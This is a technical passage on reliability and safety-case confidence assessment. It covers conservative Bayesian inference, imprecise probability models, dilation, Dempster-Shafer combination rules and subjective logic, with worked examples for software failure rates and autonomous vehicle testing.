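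Analysts used to solve CBI problems one at a time. Salako and Muhammad give a general solution for experts who divide the possible pfds into intervals and assign a probability to each. They calculate how likely the software is to handle its next m demands correctly, given its past successes and failures. For any curve the expert might have in mind within an interval, a suitably chosen point gives the same answer, so the search involves only one point per interval.

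If there were no failures, the solution has a single critical pfd, and all of each interval's probability is at the point in that interval nearest to it. This point is the upper end for intervals below the critical pfd, the lower end for intervals above it, and the critical pfd itself for the interval that contains it. This generalises the two-point prior, in which the 99% is at the top of its range and the 1% is at z.

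Failures add another critical value, and the worst-case prior has probability moved away from it. Software with a very low pfd would probably not have failed, so moving an interval's probability towards a pfd of zero gives it less weight after the update. This weakens the evidence in the system's favour.

When an expert has given only one statement, a single failure can reduce the worst-case confidence in it to zero. Suppose the shutdown system fails once in 1,000 demands, and the expert has said only that they are 99% sure the pfd is below 0.0001. The credal set includes a prior with probability 0.99 at a pfd of exactly zero and 0.01 at a pfd close to 1. The failure rules out zero, so all the remaining probability is close to 1, even though the system succeeded on the other 999 demands. Salako and Muhammad think this result shows that the stated evidence is too weak to exclude the unfavourable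 conclusion, and they reject the objection that it is too conservative. The result also helps the analyst decide what to ask next. If the expert can add that they are 99.9% sure the pfd is below 0.01, the worst-case pfd falls from nearly 1 to about 0.01.

Even with more statements, the choice of method has a large effect on how much testing a system needs. With a uniform prior over all pfds, 4,602 failure-free demands justify about 99% confidence that the next 46 will succeed. Salako and Muhammad keep only the probabilities that this prior gives to three intervals, with boundaries at 0.000001 and 0.0001, and find that in the worst case the same confidence requires 46,861 demands. If one demand fails, the totals rise to 9,229 with the full prior and 52,320 with the three intervals. As the intervals get finer, the CBI result approaches the precise one, so a precise analysis is the limiting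 case in which the expert has a justified opinion about every interval, however small.

### How many miles a vehicle must drive

Conservative methods don't always require more evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares CBI with a RAND Corporation study of how far autonomous vehicles must drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The benchmark is the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Using classical statistics, RAND found that 95% confidence requires 275 million miles without a fatality. "Confidence" has a different meaning in that study, which is that vehicles worse than the benchmark would have a probability of less than 5% of driving that far without a fatality.

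In the CBI version, the developers aim for a vehicle a hundred times safer than people, and the assessors have some confidence before road testing that they have succeeded. The worst-case prior puts this confidence at exactly the target rate and the rest at the human rate, where it is hard to tell from acceptable performance. If the initial confidence is 90%, the odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. A distance of n miles without a fatality multiplies them by about exp(1.08 × 10⁻⁸ × n), because the two rates differ by about 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. So

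n = ln(19/9) / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

With initial confidence of only 10%, the odds have to increase by a factor of 171, which requires 476 million miles. With initial confidence of 50%, the distance would be about 273 million miles, close to RAND's figure.

The saving of about 200 million miles comes entirely from the 90% prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assessors might justify this prior with simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, but say that how to support such strong beliefs still needs investigation. If the 90% is only optimism, using it in the CBI calculation will still reduce the amount of testing required.

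The comparison changes when there are fatalities. If one person dies and the claim is 4.12 deaths per billion miles, CBI with the 90% prior requires 3.9 billion miles, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. With 43 deaths and a claim of 8.72 deaths per billion miles, CBI requires 79 billion miles, compared with about 5 billion for the classical method.

Manufacturers update their vehicles while they test them. Suppose an old version has driven the required 69 million miles, and the assessors are 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe. The new version then needs about 19 million more fatality-free miles. If they are only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than it would need with the original 90% prior and no credit for the old version's miles. This is because being 80% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one is weaker support than being 90%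 sure that it meets the safety target. If the assessors are also 90% sure that the new version meets the target, they need to state that separately.

### A prior that is worst for only one question

Zhao and colleagues warn that finding the worst-case prior once and using it for every question can produce optimistic results, as the earlier example shows. After 1,000 failure-free demands, the prior that is worst for the expected pfd puts the doubtful 1% at 0.0011. Suppose we use the same prior to ask how confident the expert should now be that the pfd is below 0.0001. Only about a third of that 1% survives the tests, so the doubt seems to have fallen from 0.01 to about 0.0037.

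For this question, however, the worst prior puts the 1% doubt just above 0.0001. Systems with a pfd just above or just below that value are almost equally likely to pass the tests, so the doubt remains 0.01. The tests have reduced the worst-case expected pfd by a factor of nearly 100, but may not have increased confidence in the expert's original statement.

Misusing a bound can also make a result far too pessimistic. Before any tests, the worst-case pfd on the next demand is 0.0101. Treating this as a fixed failure rate would give a chance of about 0.00004 of surviving 1,000 demands. But the expert's statement implies a chance of at least 0.99 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90, because a system with a pfd below 0.0001 usually survives. Bishop and colleagues therefore advise searching again for the worst prior whenever the claim changes. Salako and Muhammad describe the conservatism of CBI as relative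 rather than absolute.

### Tests that resemble one another

All the calculations so far assume that test results are independent once the pfd is known. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model adds a second unknown, the probability that a failure is followed by another. If this is higher than the pfd, failures and successes both come in clusters. In the extreme case, every demand has the same result as the first, so 10,000 successes provide no more information than one.

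In one example, the assessors give a 5% probability to such positive correlation and 5% to negative correlation, in which successes and failures tend to alternate. Their lowest justifiable confidence that the pfd is below 0.0001 at first rises with each success, much as it would with independent tests. It then peaks and falls towards zero, although the system never fails. Salako and Zhao prove that, under the conditions of their model, this fall eventually occurs with any belief in positive correlation, however small. The possibility of negative correlation has almost no effect.

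A simplified example shows how successful tests can reduce confidence that a system is acceptable. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the system has an acceptable pfd of exactly 0.0001 and the tests are independent, and a 1% chance that the pfd is slightly higher and all the tests give the same result. The probability of passing 50,000 tests is less than 1% in the first case and about 99.99% in the second. Confidence that the system is acceptable therefore falls from 99% before testing to about 97% after 10,000 successes and 40% after 50,000. Such a long run of successes fits better with tests that are too easy, or an oracle that misses failures, than with independent tests of a system that sometimes fails.

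The effect depends on the worst-case assumption that an acceptable system is only just acceptable. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that confidence does not collapse if the assessor gives some probability to a system with no faults, since such a system would also explain a perfect record. If the assessor gives 70% probability to a fault-free system and 5% to positively correlated tests, the worst-case confidence approaches 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05 × 0.9999), or about 93%. More testing can't raise it because a fault-free system and identical tests produce the same record, so the assessor has to inspect the test programme instead.

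The paper also finds that a few failures can leave the assessor more confident than no failures would. An isolated failure among many successes is evidence that the results do not all just repeat the first one, and that the tests and oracle can detect a fault. This applies to systems such as vehicles, which nobody expects to be perfect. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, engineers would normally respond to a failure by taking the system offline, repairing it and starting the tests again.

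### A second claim to fall back on

Before a system has any operating record, its worst-case risk depends mainly on what happens if the safety claim is wrong. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) point to the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which careful assessments were badly wrong. Their formula has the same form as Bloomfield and Rushby's estimate of risk, but it uses two upper limits on the accident rate, the one that the claim allows and the one that assessors would still trust if the claim failed. The result is an upper bound on the probability of an accident on the next demand.

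Suppose assessors are 99% confident in a claim that the rate is at most one in a million. If they know nothing about the rate if the claim is false, it could be as high as 1, so the upper bound on the overall rate is about 0.01. Improving the claimed rate to one in a billion would barely change the bound. If the assessors can show by a separate argument that the rate would be at most 0.01 even if the claim is false, the bound is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0001.

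Such a fallback claim is usually much easier to support than the main one. It might rest on an independent layer of protection, or on a record of how badly similar claims have failed. Engineers can arrange several fallback claims in a sequence, each with its own probability of holding if the previous one fails. But the fallback must not share a premise with the main claim, for example by relying on the same hazard analysis.

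A fallback is most valuable before operation begins. With 99% confidence in a rate of one in a million and no fallback, the formula for failure-free tests gives a worst case of about one in 10,000 after 37 accident-free demands, provided they are representative and independent. After that, the worst case falls slowly. In the 2024 paper's example, assessors with 80% confidence in a rate of one in 100,000 need 1,000 accident-free demands to reach a bound of one in 10,000. These results support introducing new systems in small numbers, although somebody still bears the risk of the first demands.

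### Why complete ignorance never learns

CBI needs at least one statement from an expert. An assessor who has none could try starting with every possible distribution. Suppose this assessor wants the probability that the next plant will meet the designers' assumptions, and treats plants as independent with a common unknown chance t. The credal set then includes distributions that put all their probability on a single value of t, such as 0.01 or 0.99. Updating by Bayes' theorem leaves these distributions unchanged. They are all still in the set after eight successes in eight plants, or eight million in eight million, so the interval still runs from 0 to 1. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this belief inertia.

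A precise Bayesian avoids inertia by using a single prior, such as a uniform distribution over t, but it is hard to find one that represents ignorance. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) requires a model of ignorance to treat all possible outcomes alike and to give each outcome a probability that does not depend on how finely we divide the alternatives. No single distribution meets both requirements. For example, if a shutdown system either works or fails, equal treatment gives failure a probability of 1/2, but dividing failures into dangerous and harmless ones raises that probability to 2/3.

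Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model starts with an interval of 0 to 1 for every outcome and can still learn. With two outcomes, its credal set contains every distribution Beta(sm, s(1 − m)), where m is the average and can be anything between 0 and 1. The number s is the same for all of them and controls how firmly they hold their opinions. After k successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is (k + sm)/(n + s) for each prior. Letting m range from 0 to 1 gives

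lower probability = k / (n + s)

upper probability = (k + s) / (n + s)

With s = 2, eight successes in eight trials give an interval from 0.8 to 1. The uniform prior (m = 1/2) gives 0.9. The interval's width is s/(n + s), so it shrinks as trials accumulate, whatever their results. The interval can narrow because a fixed s excludes priors that put all their probability on a single value strictly between 0 and 1, which no data could change.

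This exclusion is an assumption, which is why statisticians speak of "near-ignorance". For example, with s = 2, before anyone has examined a plant, the model gives a probability of at most 1/3 that the first two plants will differ. A set that contained every distribution over t would allow up to 1/2. So the model is vacuous about the first plant but assumes that plants tend to resemble one another.

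The model protects against unjustified confidence, but it requires a lot of testing when failures are rare. After 1,000 failure-free demands, it gives an upper pfd of 2/1,002, or about 0.002. Reaching 0.0001 would take 19,998 failure-free demands. With the expert's 99% statement, the worst case after 1,000 demands was 0.000104. The difference between the two results after 1,000 demands shows how much the lower one depends on the expert.

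### The choice of s

The number s acts like a count of imaginary trials, so the data and the prior have equal weight when n equals s. According to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009), Walley suggests a value between 1 and 2. For two outcomes, s = 2 includes the uniform prior, and s = 1 includes Jeffreys' prior, another common choice. The interval then covers what a conventional analysis would conclude, which is a reason to think the range is sensible, but it doesn't show that either value fits a particular engineering problem. With eight successes in eight trials, s = 1 gives 0.89 to 1, so the result would meet a standard that requires a lower probability of 0.85 with s = 1 but not with s = 2.

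A small s can also be dangerous when the assessor does have prior knowledge. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) studies failures that disable several components at once, which are often so rare that the data contain none. It finds that the estimated failure probability then falls much too fast with s = 2. Suppose experts expect a failure probability of about 0.01. With s = 2, only 18 failure-free demands reduce this to 0.01 × 2/20 = 0.001. But a system whose failure probability really is 0.01 would pass 18 demands about 83% of the time, so such a record hardly justifies a tenfold reduction. With a larger s, the estimate would fall more slowly.

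Another option is to give s an interval as well. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) does this for underwater robots, using sets of Dirichlet priors for ordinary events, which produce plenty of data, and CBI for catastrophic failures, which should produce none. With ranges for both s and the prior average, surprising data can widen the interval for the average. Suppose the average is between 0.6 and 0.7 and s is between 2 and 10. After 13 successes in 20 trials, as the experts expected, the interval narrows to 0.63 to 0.67. After only 2 successes in 20, it widens to 0.15 to 0.30, which is a sign to operators that their prior knowledge may not apply to this mission. With a single s, the interval would have narrowed by the same amount in both cases.

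Near-ignorance has a more serious problem when observations can be wrong. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) shows that such errors can stop learning entirely. Suppose an oracle has a small chance of recording any failure as a success. The credal set contains priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the system always fails. A single success would rule out that extreme if the oracle were perfect, but with an imperfect oracle, a system that always fails could still produce a long run of recorded successes, however unlikely. For any such run, some priors in the set are extreme enough to remain nearly certain of failure, so the upper pfd stays at 1. CBI avoids this problem because the expert's statement allows a prior probability of at most 1% for such high pfds. Even a modest expert judgement can therefore matter more than the choice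 of s.

### Evidence that widens the interval whatever the result

A surprising result often widens an interval, as a failed test did in the network. Dilation is stranger: the interval widens for every result the assessor could have observed. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* gives an example with two coins. The first is fair. The second has an unknown chance h of landing heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The tosses are independent. The probability that the two coins match is

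0.5 × h + 0.5 × (1 − h) = 0.5

for every value of h, so the assessor starts with a precise probability of 0.5. Now the first coin lands heads. The coins match only if the second also lands heads, so the probability of a match is h, and its interval is 0 to 1. If the first coin had landed tails, the probability would be 1 − h, and the interval would again be 0 to 1. The assessor has learned the result of a fair toss and, whatever it was, has lost a precise opinion about the match.

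Dilation can also come from unknown dependence. In an example in *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023), the assessor starts with a precise belief about the second of two tosses and has a vacuous one after seeing the first. The same can happen to the subclaims of a safety case. Suppose A and B each have a probability of exactly 0.8, and nobody knows how they depend on each other. The Fréchet bounds put the probability that both are true between 0.6 and 0.8. If the assessors learn that A is true, the probability of B is between 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and 1. If they learn that A is false, it is between 0 and 1. Either result replaces the precise value of 0.8 with an interval that contains it.

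*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) points out that an imprecise model requires a choice of updating rule. Some rules can produce the opposite effect, contraction, in which the interval narrows whatever the test result. Contraction is at least as worrying in a safety case, because the assessor could claim the narrower interval without doing the test.

The philosopher Roger White used dilation in 2010 to argue against imprecise probabilities. In his example, you have no idea whether some claim is true, but a friend knows. The friend paints over a fair coin so you can't tell which side is heads, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so heads and the claim must now have the same probability.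 But before the toss, heads had a probability of 0.5 and the claim had an interval of 0 to 1.

An assessor who updates every distribution in the set has to widen the probability of heads to the interval from 0 to 1. White finds this absurd, because the assessor knows the coin is fair, and seeing an unfamiliar claim on it seems to be no evidence about whether it landed heads. The assessor also knew before the toss that the interval would be the same whichever side came up. White concludes that the claim should have had a probability of 0.5 from the start.

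Jim Joyce replied that the sentence is relevant to how the coin landed. If the claim has probability c, then heads has probability c when the claim faces up and 1 − c when its negation does. The sentence is irrelevant only if c is exactly 0.5, so anyone who insists that heads should stay at 0.5 is assuming that precise value for c, which the evidence does not support. The two results also leave you in different positions, although the intervals look the same, because later evidence for the claim would raise the probability of heads in the first case and lower it in the second.

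Joyce's reply seems right about what the assessor knows. White's example has some force against summaries that record only the interval, since an interval of 0 to 1 hides the link between heads and the claim. It also raises a practical problem, because an assessor who faces dilation and judges a system by its lower probability may prefer not to look at free evidence. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a precise Bayesian never expects to make a worse decision by looking at such evidence first.

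Suppose assessors give subclaim A a probability of exactly 0.8, then commission a review from someone whose chance of being right is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1, whether or not A is true. A's interval then becomes 0 to 1 whether the reviewer approves or rejects the requirements. A precise Bayesian who assumed an average reliability of 0.5 would stay at 0.8 in both cases, ignoring the review without any evidence that it was worthless.

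The assessors can narrow the interval by finding out more about the reviewer. If they can show only that the reviewer does no worse than chance, approval gives an interval of 0.8 to 1 and rejection gives 0 to 0.8. If they can show that the reviewer is right at least 70% of the time, approval gives 0.90 to 1 and rejection gives 0 to 0.63. Checking a few of the reviewer's past reviews could therefore be more useful than getting a second review from another unknown person.

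## Belief functions and subjective logic

Belief functions let an assessor leave some weight uncommitted between "true" and "false". They come from mathematics that Arthur Dempster published in 1967 and Glenn Shafer extended in 1976 into a general theory of evidence, which engineers usually call Dempster-Shafer theory. Subjective logic is a later, related method that connects such weights to counts of observations. Both produce intervals, as credal sets do, but they combine evidence by different rules, and the results can differ a great deal.

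### Mass, belief and plausibility

For a single claim, the assessor divides a total weight of 1, called mass, among "true", "false" and the pair "true or false". Mass on the pair supports neither answer. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) gives the example of an indicator light, with a mass of 0.2 on "on", 0.5 on "off" and 0.3 on "on or off".

The belief in a statement is the total mass on sets that guarantee it, and its plausibility is one minus the belief in its negation. For a claim, with m for mass,

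belief = m(true)

plausibility = 1 − m(false) = m(true) + m(true or false)

The belief that the light is on is therefore 0.2, and the plausibility is 0.5. They form an interval whose width is the uncommitted mass. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a case with three possibilities, in which a noisy sensor reads a traffic signal. The belief in "red or yellow" is the sum of the masses on "red", "yellow" and "red or yellow".

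With two possibilities, a belief function and a credal set contain the same information. A probability interval from 0.6 to 0.9 for "true" corresponds to a mass of 0.6 on "true", 0.1 on "false" and 0.3 on the pair. With more possibilities, every belief function still corresponds to a credal set, which we get by sharing out each mass among the members of its set in every possible way. But some credal sets have no matching belief function. Suppose a shutdown failure must have exactly one of three causes, and an engineer says only that none of them has a probability above 0.5. Each pair of causes then has a lower probability of 0.5, and each single cause has a lower probability of zero. To match this, a belief function would need a mass of 0.5 on each of the three pairs, so its masses would add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

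### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying their masses. Suppose two inspectors report that the software meets its requirements. The first puts a mass of 0.8 on "true" and the second 0.7, and both leave the rest uncommitted. We can think of each mass as the chance that the inspector's report is reliable, where an unreliable report is no evidence either way. If the inspectors' reliabilities are independent, the probability that both reports are unreliable is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. In every other case at least one reliable report supports the claim, so the belief is 0.94 and the interval is 0.94 to 1. This is the same calculation as earlier for two independent lines of evidence.

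Now suppose that the inspectors flatly disagree. One puts 0.9 on "true", the other puts 0.9 on "false", and each leaves 0.1 uncommitted. The products are:

| | First inspector: "true", 0.9 | First inspector: uncommitted, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Second inspector: "false", 0.9 | 0.81, contradiction | 0.09 on "false" |
| Second inspector: uncommitted, 0.1 | 0.09 on "true" | 0.01 uncommitted |

The two reports can't both be reliable, so Dempster's rule discards the 0.81 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.19, a step called normalisation. This gives 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 0.474 for "true", the same for "false", and 0.01 / 0.19 ≈ 0.053 uncommitted. The interval for "true" is about 0.474 to 0.526. The envelope of the inspectors' own intervals (0.9 to 1 and 0 to 0.1) runs from 0 to 1.

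If the reliabilities are 0.9 and independent, normalisation is ordinary conditioning on the fact that at least one report is unreliable, with no reason to suspect one more than the other. But two such inspectors would contradict each other at most 19% of the time, so a contradiction is also a reason to doubt the 0.9s, which Dempster's rule takes as given. The resulting interval is also narrower than either inspector's, and a regulator who saw only 0.474 to 0.526 might mistake it for a careful measurement of a probability of one half.

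Lotfi Zadeh, a computer scientist, gave a well-known example in which Dempster's rule of combination produces an unreasonable result. In a version adapted to a failed test, one expert assigns a mass of 0.99 to a sensor fault and 0.01 to a power supply fault, while the other assigns 0.99 to a software fault and 0.01 to a power supply fault. The power supply is the only cause that neither expert excludes, so after normalisation it has a mass of 1, although both experts thought it very unlikely.

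Yager's rule moves the contradictory mass to "true or false" and leaves the other products alone. For the two inspectors, that makes 0.82 uncommitted and gives an interval of 0.09 to 0.91. Another option is to keep the 0.81 separate, as a visible measure of conflict. Yager's rule differs from Dempster's only when there is conflict, but averaging the masses or taking the envelope gives a lower belief even when the inspectors agree:

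| Rule | 0.8 and 0.7, both on "true" | 0.9 on "true", 0.9 on "false" |
|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.94 to 1 | 0.474 to 0.526 |
| Yager | 0.94 to 1 | 0.09 to 0.91 |
| Average of the masses | 0.75 to 1 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Envelope | 0.70 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

A drawback of Yager's rule is that the order of combination can change the answer. Suppose a third inspector also puts 0.9 on "true". If the analyst combines the two who disagree and then adds the third, the interval is about 0.83 to 0.99. Starting with the two who agree gives about 0.10 to 0.99, as does combining all three at once and moving the conflict only at the end. Dempster's rule gives about 0.91 to 0.92 in any order.

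Dependence between sources is a more common problem than direct contradiction. *Conjunctive and Disjunctive Combination of Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2007) notes that Dempster's rule assumes distinct bodies of evidence. If two inspectors read the same test report and each assigns 0.8 to "true", the rule gives 0.96, though there is only one report. Denœux's cautious rule is for reliable sources whose evidence may overlap. Under this rule, combining a belief function with itself leaves it unchanged. If one source assigns 0.8 to "true" and the other 0.7, the rule gives a belief of 0.8, which is also the lower Fréchet bound for two lines of evidence when either is enough to establish the claim.

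Dempster's rule also gives a different answer in the dilation example, where a reviewer of unknown reliability judged a subclaim whose probability was exactly 0.8. Updating every distribution in the credal set widened that probability to the interval from 0 to 1. A belief function represents complete ignorance about the reviewer by leaving all the mass uncommitted between "right" and "wrong", and Dempster's rule then keeps the subclaim at 0.8 whatever the review concludes. This avoids dilation, but it is the same answer a precise Bayesian gives and has the same drawback.

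### From premises to a conclusion

Applying belief functions to a safety case also requires a model of the link between premises and claim. Guiochet and colleagues distinguish doubt about the evidence (whether the tests are trustworthy) from doubt about the inference (whether the tests support the claim). They always set the mass on "false" to zero, so every interval has an upper end of 1 and they only need to calculate the lower end, which is the confidence. This restriction lets them use ordinary Bayesian network software.

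With a single premise, the confidence in the claim is p × g, where g is the confidence in the premise and p is the confidence in the inference. With two premises that support the claim independently, which they call an alternative argument, it is

1 − (1 − p₁g₁)(1 − p₂g₂)

In their example, a claim has one premise with g₁ = 0.8 and p₁ = 0.9 and another with g₂ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.7. The premises contribute 0.72 and 0.49, so the confidence is 1 − 0.28 × 0.51 ≈ 0.857. Dempster's rule would give the same result for two sources with masses of 0.72 and 0.49 on "true". They then vary one input at a time to see which ones affect the confidence most. Changing g₁ from 0 to 1 moves the confidence from 0.49 to 0.949, the widest range of any input.

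A complementary argument needs its premises together, as when each one deals with a different hazard. Here p₁ and p₂ are weights for how much the loss of each premise would reduce confidence, and the formula is

v × [g₁g₂ + g₁(1 − g₂)(1 − p₂) + (1 − g₁)g₂(1 − p₁)], where v = (p₁ + p₂)/2

With the same four numbers, v is 0.8 and the confidence falls to about 0.517. If both weights are 1, the formula reduces to the product g₁g₂.

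If v is set to the average weight, adding an argument can lower confidence in a claim even when the assessors are completely confident in that argument. Suppose a safety case deals with one serious hazard of weight 1, and the assessors are completely confident in that part, so confidence in the claim is 1. The developers then add an argument about a minor hazard of weight 0.1, and the assessors are completely confident in that too. The average weight v is now 0.55, so confidence in the claim drops to 0.55. The problem could affect most of a real case. In an application of the method to a rehabilitation robot, the network had 65 nodes and only two alternative arguments, and all the others were complementary.

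The same French laboratory, LAAS-CNRS, later dropped the restriction on disbelief. Its *Safety arguments and confidence quantification* describes a model with belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and new rules for premises that are complementary or redundant. Rui Wang and colleagues developed the model in several papers. *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment* sorts inferences into three types by their effect on confidence, and *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* formalises the measures and how they spread through the argument. The model also needs values for its parameters. For *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case*, the researchers took railway standards that recommend techniques without explaining how these lead to safety, drew the missing argument, and surveyed safety experts to estimate how much belief each step deserved. The survey is useful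 as a record of expert opinion, but it doesn't test whether the techniques work.

Idmessaoud and colleagues write the link as logical rules and give each rule its own mass. *Quantifying confidence of safety cases with belief functions* presents an earlier version of this approach. For a claim that needs three premises, the expert judges the rule "if all three are true, the claim is true", with mass r, and for each premise the rule "if this premise is false, the claim is false", with mass s. If b stands for belief in a premise and d for disbelief, and all the judgements are independent, then

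belief in the claim = r × b₁ × b₂ × b₃

disbelief in the claim = 1 − (1 − s₁d₁)(1 − s₂d₂)(1 − s₃d₃)

For alternative premises the pattern reverses. One true premise is enough to support the claim, and disbelief requires all of them to be false.

The rules about false premises deal with a problem from the shutdown system, where a failed argument did not show that the system was unsafe. The earlier intervals for its subclaims give beliefs of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 and disbeliefs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.01. Suppose r is 1. The belief in the top claim is 0.504, and the upper end depends on s:

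| Mass on "if this premise is false, the system is unsafe" | Interval for the top claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.504 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.504 to 0.922 |
| 1 | 0.504 to 0.846 |

An analyst who uses this method has to state how damaging each failure would be, which takes four extra judgements for a step with three premises. Different joint belief functions may also fit the same rules, as Black and Laskey (2013) show by example in *Hierarchical Evidence and Belief Functions*. Suppose an expert puts 0.9 on "if the tests pass, the software is correct", and someone then proves that the software is incorrect. If the analyst encodes the rule as a logical implication, this produces a belief of 0.9 that the tests did not pass, which the expert may not have intended.

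### Levels instead of numbers

The experts who supply these masses often express their judgments in words first. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* argues that the numbers in such methods are often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs". If an expert says "high confidence" and a conversion table turns that into 0.8, the later multiplications depend on a numerical difference between "high" and "very high" that the expert never judged.

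The qualitative version therefore keeps only the order of the levels, so nobody has to say how far apart they are. Roughly, it replaces multiplication with taking the lower level and addition with taking the higher one. If a claim needs two premises, and one has strong support and the other moderate support, the claim has moderate support. *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases* is similarly motivated but mixes qualitative and quantitative methods. It uses expressions such as "very high belief" and a small programming language that describes how they propagate up the argument.

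Small doubts don't accumulate when support is graded in qualitative levels. Twenty necessary premises with strong support still give strong support for the conclusion, whereas twenty independent premises at 0.95 gave a lower probability of only 0.36. Two independent reasons that each give moderate support for the same claim also give only moderate support together, although most people would think that two such reasons support it more than one. An analyst can find the weakest premise with a qualitative calculation, but needs numbers to judge whether the case has too many premises to be believable.

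### Opinions in subjective logic

Subjective logic describes an assessor's view of a claim with four numbers, together called an opinion. Belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u are the masses assigned to "true", "false" and the set containing both, so they add up to 1. The base rate a is the probability the assessor would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is b + a × u, so the base rate is the fraction of the uncommitted mass u that counts towards the claim when someone needs a single figure.

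If r observations support the claim and s count against it, the opinion is

b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

W is a prior weight, usually 2 for a claim that is either true or false. Eight plants that all met the designers' assumptions give b = 0.8, d = 0 and u = 0.2, which matches the interval from the imprecise Dirichlet model. Every opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W, and the formulas for combining opinions are a convenient way to combine these distributions.

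A single probability of 0.5 can represent either no evidence or evenly balanced evidence, and the mapping separates the two. With no observations, u is 1. With nine favourable and nine unfavourable observations, b and d are both 0.45 and u is 0.1. If all 18 observations are favourable, u is still 0.1, but the Beta distribution is less than half as wide as in the balanced case. Advocates of subjective logic therefore distinguish first-order confidence (how much mass the assessor has committed) from second-order confidence (how narrow the distribution is).

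Cumulative fusion combines independent opinions about the same claim by adding their observation counts. For the two inspectors who agreed, the masses of 0.8 and 0.7 correspond to 8 and about 4.7 favourable observations. The total of 12.7 gives a belief of about 0.864, compared with 0.94 from Dempster's rule. For the two who disagreed, 18 observations on each side give an interval of 0.474 to 0.526, the same as Dempster's rule. The results differ when sources agree because a report settles the question under Dempster's rule if it is reliable, whereas in cumulative fusion it is a sample from which to estimate a proportion.

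Estimating a proportion suits the subclaim about operating conditions, where the assessor can count plants. It is much less suitable for "the requirements are complete", because there is no long-run frequency that favourable reviews could be samples of.

Counts are easiest to get once a system is running. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold, such as a limit on how often a sensor disagrees with its backup. The system meets or violates each indicator, and the amount and consistency of the data determine the opinion. Negating an opinion swaps belief and disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged, so growing belief that the system is violating an indicator can become growing disbelief in the claim that depends on it.

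### A worked argument from 2026

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Benjamin Herd, Jessica Kelly and colleagues apply subjective logic to a whole argument. They assign an opinion to each goal, assumption and piece of evidence, and treat each link as an operation on opinions. A link from a premise to a conclusion needs two more opinions about the conclusion, one assuming the premise is true and one assuming it is false. These two opinions express how good the inference is.

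Assumptions work the same way. The assessor can keep a claim conditional ("safe, if the assumption holds") or combine it with the opinion about the assumption. An assessor who combines them marks the assumption as used so that nobody discounts for it again higher in the argument, which prevents one kind of double counting.

Their example has a top goal that needs two hazards to be under control. The first hazard has two independent lines of support, although only one of them has any evidence. The second has two alternative safety measures, and either would be enough. Every link has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premise is true, and full disbelief if the premise is false. With opinions written as (belief, disbelief, uncertainty), the calculation runs as follows:

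| Step | Opinion |
|---|---|
| Evidence on the first hazard | (0.90, 0, 0.10) |
| Evidence on the two measures against the second hazard | (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| First hazard under control | (0.82, 0, 0.18) |
| Second hazard under control | (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) |
| Top goal | (0.74, 0.05, 0.21) |

Even with full belief in every piece of evidence, the top goal reaches only (0.86, 0, 0.14), and the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the links. The top goal is vacuous if the evidence is vacuous.

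The belief of 0.74 in the top goal is higher than the lower bound that ordinary interval arithmetic gives from the same evidence. Two independent goals with lower probabilities of 0.82 and 0.85 are both true with a lower probability of 0.82 × 0.85 ≈ 0.70, and the final link reduces this to about 0.66. Subjective logic gives about 0.78 before the final link, because its "and" operator moves some of the uncommitted mass into belief so that the expected probabilities multiply correctly. The amount moved depends on the base rates. The "or" operator similarly moves some uncommitted mass into disbelief. For the top goal, interval arithmetic with independent inputs gives a range of 0.66 to 0.97, while the published opinion implies 0.74 to 0.95. This range is a third narrower because of a default base rate of 0.5, so the belief from this calculation is not a reliable lower bound.

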